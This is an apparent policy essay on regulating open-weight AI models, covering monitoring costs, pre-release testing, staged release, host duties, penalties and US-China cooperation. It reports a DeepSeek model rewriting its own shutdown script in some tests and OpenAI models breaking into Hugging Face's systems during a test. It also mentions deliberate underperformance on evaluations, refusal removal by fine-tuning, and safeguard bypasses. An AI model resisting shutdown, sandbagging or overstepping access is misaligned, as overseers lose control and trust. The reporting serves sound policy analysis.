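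Ansari compares this work to the fight against money laundering, in which banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. More than 200 jurisdictions have built that system over about 30 years, including the agencies that exchange information across borders. AI providers can already do much of what banks do in that system, but governments would still have to create and staff the agencies that receive the reports.

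Cheaper monitoring may reduce privacy. When checking is expensive, a provider can save money by examining only a small part of its traffic, but at a cost of 1% it can afford to examine everything. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow.

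### Who gets the savings

Large providers gain most, because they have access to the main model's intermediate numbers, many examples of misuse and enough traffic to keep a guard model in constant use. Cheap monitoring also matters to companies that host open-weight models and compete on price. A host whose monitoring adds 24% to its costs may lose customers to one that doesn't monitor, but an extra 1% is hard to notice. For the same reason, hosts could now meet a legal duty to monitor more easily, at least the automated part.

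Small operators can run a guard model too. If the hospital mentioned earlier runs the 30-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a guard with 4 billion parameters fits on the same card, because it takes up only 2 GB at four bits per weight. The guard would use about 0.012 Wh to read a 1,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer, roughly 1% of what the main model uses to produce the answer, but the hospital would still need someone to check the alarms.

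Cheaper monitoring helps operators who want to monitor their AI systems or can be legally required to, but a fraudster using the same hardware still has no reason to do so.

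## What could policy do about capable models that run anywhere?

Anthropic suspended its strongest models in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. The order required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A similar order could not stop people from using an open-weight model, because they have their own copies. Governments instead have to act before a developer publishes the weights, work through the companies that distribute them, or prepare for misuse and punish it.

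| Proposal | Who has to act | Effect on weights that are already public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Developers and testers | None |
| Staged release | Developers | None |
| Safeguards in the weights | Developers | None |
| Duties on hosts and repositories | Companies that run or distribute models | They can stop offering a model, but private copies remain |
| Checks on personal devices | Makers of chips and operating systems | Could block known files |
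| Penalties for harmful use | Police and courts | Apply whatever model the offender used |
| Agreements with China | Governments | None |
| Preparing during the lag | Leading developers and defenders | Reduces the harm the models can do |

### Testing before the weights are public

Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. For an open model, testers should switch off the developer's filters and try to remove the model's refusals, because users can do both. Some open models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none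 of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Testing works when a government has authority over the developer and the weights are still private. The computing is cheap, since ten of AISI's long hacking runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at Z.ai's advertised price. Most of the burden comes from the specialist work of designing the tests and from the delay. Puri adds that a regulator would have to keep updating its tests, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

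A more basic problem is that a model can gain abilities after it has passed. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had not set out to improve that skill so much. Anyone who approved GLM-5.2 in June was also approving the starting point for a model much better at such attacks two months later. Defenders of testing can reply that few criminals have Z.ai's staff and computers, and that testers can do some fine-tuning themselves and leave a safety margin. These steps make a pass more informative, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

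The exemption for less capable models should depend on a fixed level of capability. An exemption based on distance from the frontier would cover increasingly capable models every year, as a fixed compute threshold does.

In the United States, requiring developers to get permission to publish weights might also conflict with constitutional free-speech protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The White House currently has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The Next Web reports that the scheme does not yet cover open models.

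### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give access gradually by hosting the model first, then sharing the weights with vetted partners, and publishing them only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3, planning about two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners between launching the hosted model and releasing the weights. Pilz and colleagues recommend a more restrictive version in which responsible researchers get access to the weights but the public does not.

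*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under a formal policy DeepSeek adopted on 3 December, a model needs one approval for the company's hosted service and another for open release. The two decisions involve different risks because people who download the weights do not get the provider's filters. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and in 12% with them.

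DeepSeek will compare each model it considers publishing with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models. This makes sense because publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public. But the comparison can also justify a series of small steps that add up to a large increase in dangerous capabilities. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 10% better at some dangerous task than the best one available, the last will be 2.6 times as good as the original. A fixed limit would prevent this. DeepSeek's policy refers to a set of red-line categories published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could serve as such a limit if the company enforces it.

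Staged release suits developers that run a hosted service and can delay releasing the weights. Customers who need private copies get them later, and the developer decides who counts as a trusted partner. The hosted stage shows how real customers misuse the model while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Critics can fairly object that a two-week delay only postpones the danger, and this benefit answers them only if developers sometimes do keep the weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model. Without one, a cautious company may lose users to a less cautious rival. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan argues for common standards that would start as voluntary commitments and could later become law.

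### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred examples of compliance may be enough, because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

A developer can instead keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This should work best where the danger lies in specialised facts, such as how to make a particular virus more transmissible. It works less well for hacking. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, guesses that a model can learn most of the relevant skills by becoming extremely good at programming, which it can practise on public code. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the model's ability to write exploits intact, which is consistent with his guess.

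Filtering also requires developers to search trillions of tokens for hazardous material, and a model trained on little virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher. The main objection is that a user can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the removed texts or pasting them into the prompt. But the user must first find those texts and know which ones matter, which is the help a novice wanted from the model. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs than against trained biologists.

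Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. The general idea is to confine hazardous knowledge to separate parts of the network, which the developer can leave out of the public version and keep for vetted users. A vetted vaccine researcher would then still have access to that knowledge. Amodei calls the research promising, but it is still far from a safeguard that legislators could require.

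Other proposals depend on software around the model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight guard that checks text and images against written rules. Puri discusses watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text or speech as AI-generated. Both help an honest operator, but a fraudster who controls the machine can leave out the guard or choose a voice generator that adds no watermark.

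### Duties on hosting companies and model repositories

Hosting companies run open-weight models for customers, so a law could require them to identify those customers, screen requests and keep logs. Repositories such as Hugging Face, which only distribute the files, could reject models that have not passed a safety test, take down versions altered to remove refusals, and record which model each version came from. If they also kept contact details for users who download a model, its developer could warn those users about a fault.

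Host duties work best for models that are too big for most people's machines, because few customers will run such models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs a server even when compressed to 1.4 TB. Automated monitoring can use as little as about 1% of a host's computing, as described earlier, though the host also needs staff to follow up alarms. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies should also prepare ways to quickly shut down models that are causing harm. They note that such companies have refused service before, as when Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

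Duties on model repositories are weaker, because files are easy to copy. At 100 megabits per second, downloading a 14 GB model that runs on a gaming card takes about 19 minutes, and downloading the 1.4 TB version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 31 hours. If a repository removes a popular small model after a day, people will already have downloaded it and can keep sharing it directly.

Some criminals will use a host or repository in a country without such rules. But many offenders are not very skilled or patient, and an obscure foreign host may be slower, more expensive or itself a fraud. The duties would also help ordinary users, who would get warnings about faulty models and fewer tampered files. Legislators should be more careful with registers of downloads, which would contain the names of journalists and researchers along with those of a few criminals. A criminal could also easily give a false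 name.

### Checks on personal devices

A graphics card's control software could block forbidden models from loading. The simplest method would compare the file's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents, with a list of banned ones. This would take little computation and would not need to send anything to the authorities, but it would be very easy to defeat, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Quantising a model changes nearly all of its weights.

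Device checks are the hardest of the proposals to justify. A more robust check would have to examine what the model does, which means reading people's private conversations with it. Even then, the owner could install other control software or use an older card. Device checks suit an employer that already manages its staff's laptops, or a phone whose maker approves every app. On personal computers, they would put millions of innocent people under surveillance while missing the few determined to evade them. Photo-editing programs deter casual counterfeiting by refusing to open scans of banknotes, and supporters can say that even weak device checks would deter casual misuse of models in the same way. But those programs detect a fixed pattern on the banknotes, and a model's weights have no equivalent.

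### Penalties for harmful use

Governments can punish harmful uses of AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the offender uses AI, and governments can add heavier sentences when AI increases the scale of a crime, or create offences for new harms such as fake sexual images. This approach leaves lawful users alone and works whatever the model's size. The industry also favours it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Nvidia and signed by Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, among others, asks for protections tied to real and demonstrated harms.

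Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the sentence. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $50,000 and would count a conviction as a loss of $1 million.

| | Chance of conviction | Expected loss | Worth the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 1% | $10,000 | Yes |
| Sentence twice as heavy | 1% | $20,000 | Yes |
| Better investigation | 10% | $100,000 | No |

Crimes are harder to investigate when people run models privately, because no provider holds logs, so most of the cost of this policy is in police work. Investigators can still trace payments, telephone numbers and the servers that an attack came from.

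However, punishment comes after the harm and does little to deter foreign gangs, hostile governments or someone willing to die in an attack. Society already tolerates some fraud, and courts can order compensation for it, so these limits are acceptable for most fraud but not for a pandemic.

### Agreements that include China

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so American or European release rules would not cover the most important developers. An agreement with China could commit each government to test its own companies' models for a common list of dangerous abilities and to block the release of weights for models that fail. It would work best against threats that both sides fear, above all terrorists and criminals with access to biological or cyber weapons. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest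 too.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several good reasons for Beijing to like open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract money and talent, and undercut American companies' prices. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve every customer. Webster argues that the government could stop releases, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet so closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

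China is considering limits on exports of its AI models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to its list of restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting them, and models trained on what China calls "core data" could not be exported at all, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft rules apply to transfers of the technology itself, not to online services. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and are allowed to release models openly.

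If the rules take effect, Chinese officials will have a checkpoint before a company publishes weights abroad, and an agreement would need such a checkpoint. But the rules focus on data, sensitive uses and computing power, so they would not necessarily stop a company from publishing a model that is good at hacking.

Diplomacy has produced little so far. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the May summit in Beijing that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of these models. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the leaders had apparently discussed AI only briefly. China announced an official dialogue but gave no date. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On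 Now* (2026) still considers open-weight models an unusually promising subject for cooperation, provided that neither side uses it to score points.

Each side would give up some freedom of action and some secrecy, because a useful test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a government knows about its own weaknesses. Compliance would be easier to check for open weights than for most arms control. Once a company publishes a model, foreign experts can download it and test it themselves, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. They would discover a violation too late to undo that release, but in time to object before the next one.

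*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the US government make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Good American models would give hospitals and companies a better choice. Criminals would still choose whichever model refuses least, so this policy would complement an agreement but could not replace one.

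### Using the lag to prepare

All these measures may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but the delay is useful if defenders use it. Because the companies that spend most on computing tend to reach such abilities first, Pilz and colleagues recommend that:

1. these companies test their new models for dangerous abilities and estimate how soon others will have them;
2. governments require them to share the results, publicly or with selected officials;
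3. officials decide whether to try to stop the ability from spreading or to build defences against it;
4. the companies use their stronger models to help with the defence.

The last step may need public money, because a company earns little by defending people who are not its customers. It may also need new legal permissions, because an AI system that protects a hospital's network has to have access to it, and one that detects manipulation may have to read private messages.

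Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start on attackers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

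Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and the maintainers had confirmed fixes for only 97. That is about 15 fixes a week since early April, and at that pace the rest would take nearly two years. The real pace should be faster, because many of the reports were only days or weeks old by then. Still, if open models needed seven months to match Mythos Preview, defenders' head start would have ended in November.

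Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and its engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. Mozilla has paid staff and can update most users' browsers automatically. Many open-source projects have neither advantage, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

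The security expert Bruce Schneier is more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project good publicity, objects that Anthropic will not release the details behind its figures, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's fixes are real whether or not he is right about Mythos. But if he is, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models, and the partners' head start was shorter than it looked.

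The useful time is the lag minus the time defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users. Suppose the lag is six months. A browser maker that needs one month for each step finishes with three months to spare. A hospital whose scanners get new software once a year could need 14 months, which leaves it exposed for eight months. Publishing a fix can help attackers because it points to the flaw, as Epoch AI showed in October with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

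Governments could therefore gain more from paying maintainers and replacing old equipment than from finding more flaws. Both are worth doing even if forecasts of the lag are wrong, because fixing a flaw protects against attackers whichever model they use.

### Why the same plan may fail for biology

Some features of software favour the defender. The owner of a program can search it for flaws before anyone attacks, a programmer can often fix a flaw in days, and copying the fix costs nothing. Human bodies cannot be updated this way. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. A cure designed on a computer would also still have to be turned into a real treatment. Amodei fears that a capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials,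 while developing, making and distributing a defence would take years in the best case.

A lag of several months is far too short for that. There may be no lag at all for specialised biological models, which can need so little computing that they do not have to appear first at a large company. Pilz and colleagues put the training of an early AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, at 10^20 operations. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would do that in about three days. AlphaFold is a research tool, but a more dangerous model of similar size would be within reach of a great many people.

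Defenders can still prepare by controlling what an attacker needs besides a model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and having companies that make DNA to order check each order against known pathogens. Both measures work regardless of where the model ran, but they need to be in place before the ability spreads, and suppliers in other countries have to take part. The case for withholding weights is much stronger for biology than for software, because waiting to see how much harm a public model does could be catastrophic.

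### The dispute over openness

The argument became a public fight in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of copying American models through distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open models, and that David Sacks suspected them of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. Within days, dozens of companies signed the open letter against restrictions. OpenAI signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), while Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not.

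Lambert opposes broad limits on open models. He recalls that people called them extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. He argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology while another country took the lead. He also doesn't want the security of the world's software to depend on one private company's judgement. But he is less sure about hacking than about earlier fears, because weak software is already a danger. If open models keep up in hacking ability and models like Mythos do little for defence, he would consider monitoring that ability and, if necessary, regulating it.

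When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. The July letter argued more generally that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". That rule would not restrict most open models, so he and Lambert disagree less about the principle than about how much evidence of danger should justify withholding a model.

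AISI takes a position between them. It lists benefits of open models, including for its own research, but warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a risk of misuse that nobody can reverse. It thinks that no current method guarantees safety, but that several together could reduce the risk considerably.

The evidence on hacking has changed quickly, and both camps can cite some of it. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. That suggested the alarm was premature. But a few weeks later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then warned that open models with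 such skills would make cyberattacks considerably worse.

Closed models can be unsafe too. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix those weaknesses, but Z.ai cannot fix a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's server. This difference justifies a higher standard for open release when a model has an ability that could do great and irreversible harm. It does not justify restricting the many open models that lack such abilities, and Papadatos, Amodei and Lambert could probably all accept that.

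### Should governments subsidise efficient AI?

Governments fund efficient chips and models to save electricity or to build up an industry. The July letter encourages this. It asks for cheaper access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and argues that AI will be affordable only if organisations use efficient, specialised models for everyday work. The same research also lets capable models run on more private machines, so it is reasonable to ask whether officials should count that as a drawback.

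Governments probably should not stop funding most efficiency research. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models smaller and cheaper, as Puri notes, so public money changes the timing only slightly. If algorithms improved sixfold a year without subsidies and 6.6-fold with them, the computation needed for a given ability would fall a thousandfold in 3.9 years without subsidies and 3.7 years with them, a difference of about ten weeks. The public would get lower energy use per answer, cheaper monitoring and better tools for hospitals and schools. A funding agency also cannot easily separate safe efficiency research from dangerous efficiency research, because a better way to quantise a model works equally well on a medical assistant and a hacking tool.

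Ten weeks could matter if defenders were close to finishing an important repair, and a large national programme might have a bigger effect than this example assumes. The effect also depends on the type of project. Better cooling and power supplies save electricity in data centres but don't help someone run a model on a gaming card. Fitting the best open model onto a laptop widens access but saves little electricity, because private machines use a tiny share of AI's total. A government whose only aim is to protect the climate can therefore spend most of its money on data-centre efficiency and hardly affect access.

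A government that wants small models for industrial reasons is deliberately choosing wider access. It can still require developers it funds to test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish the weights. Testing would cost little compared with the grant, and the condition would apply to the release of a particular model, leaving researchers free to work on efficiency itself.
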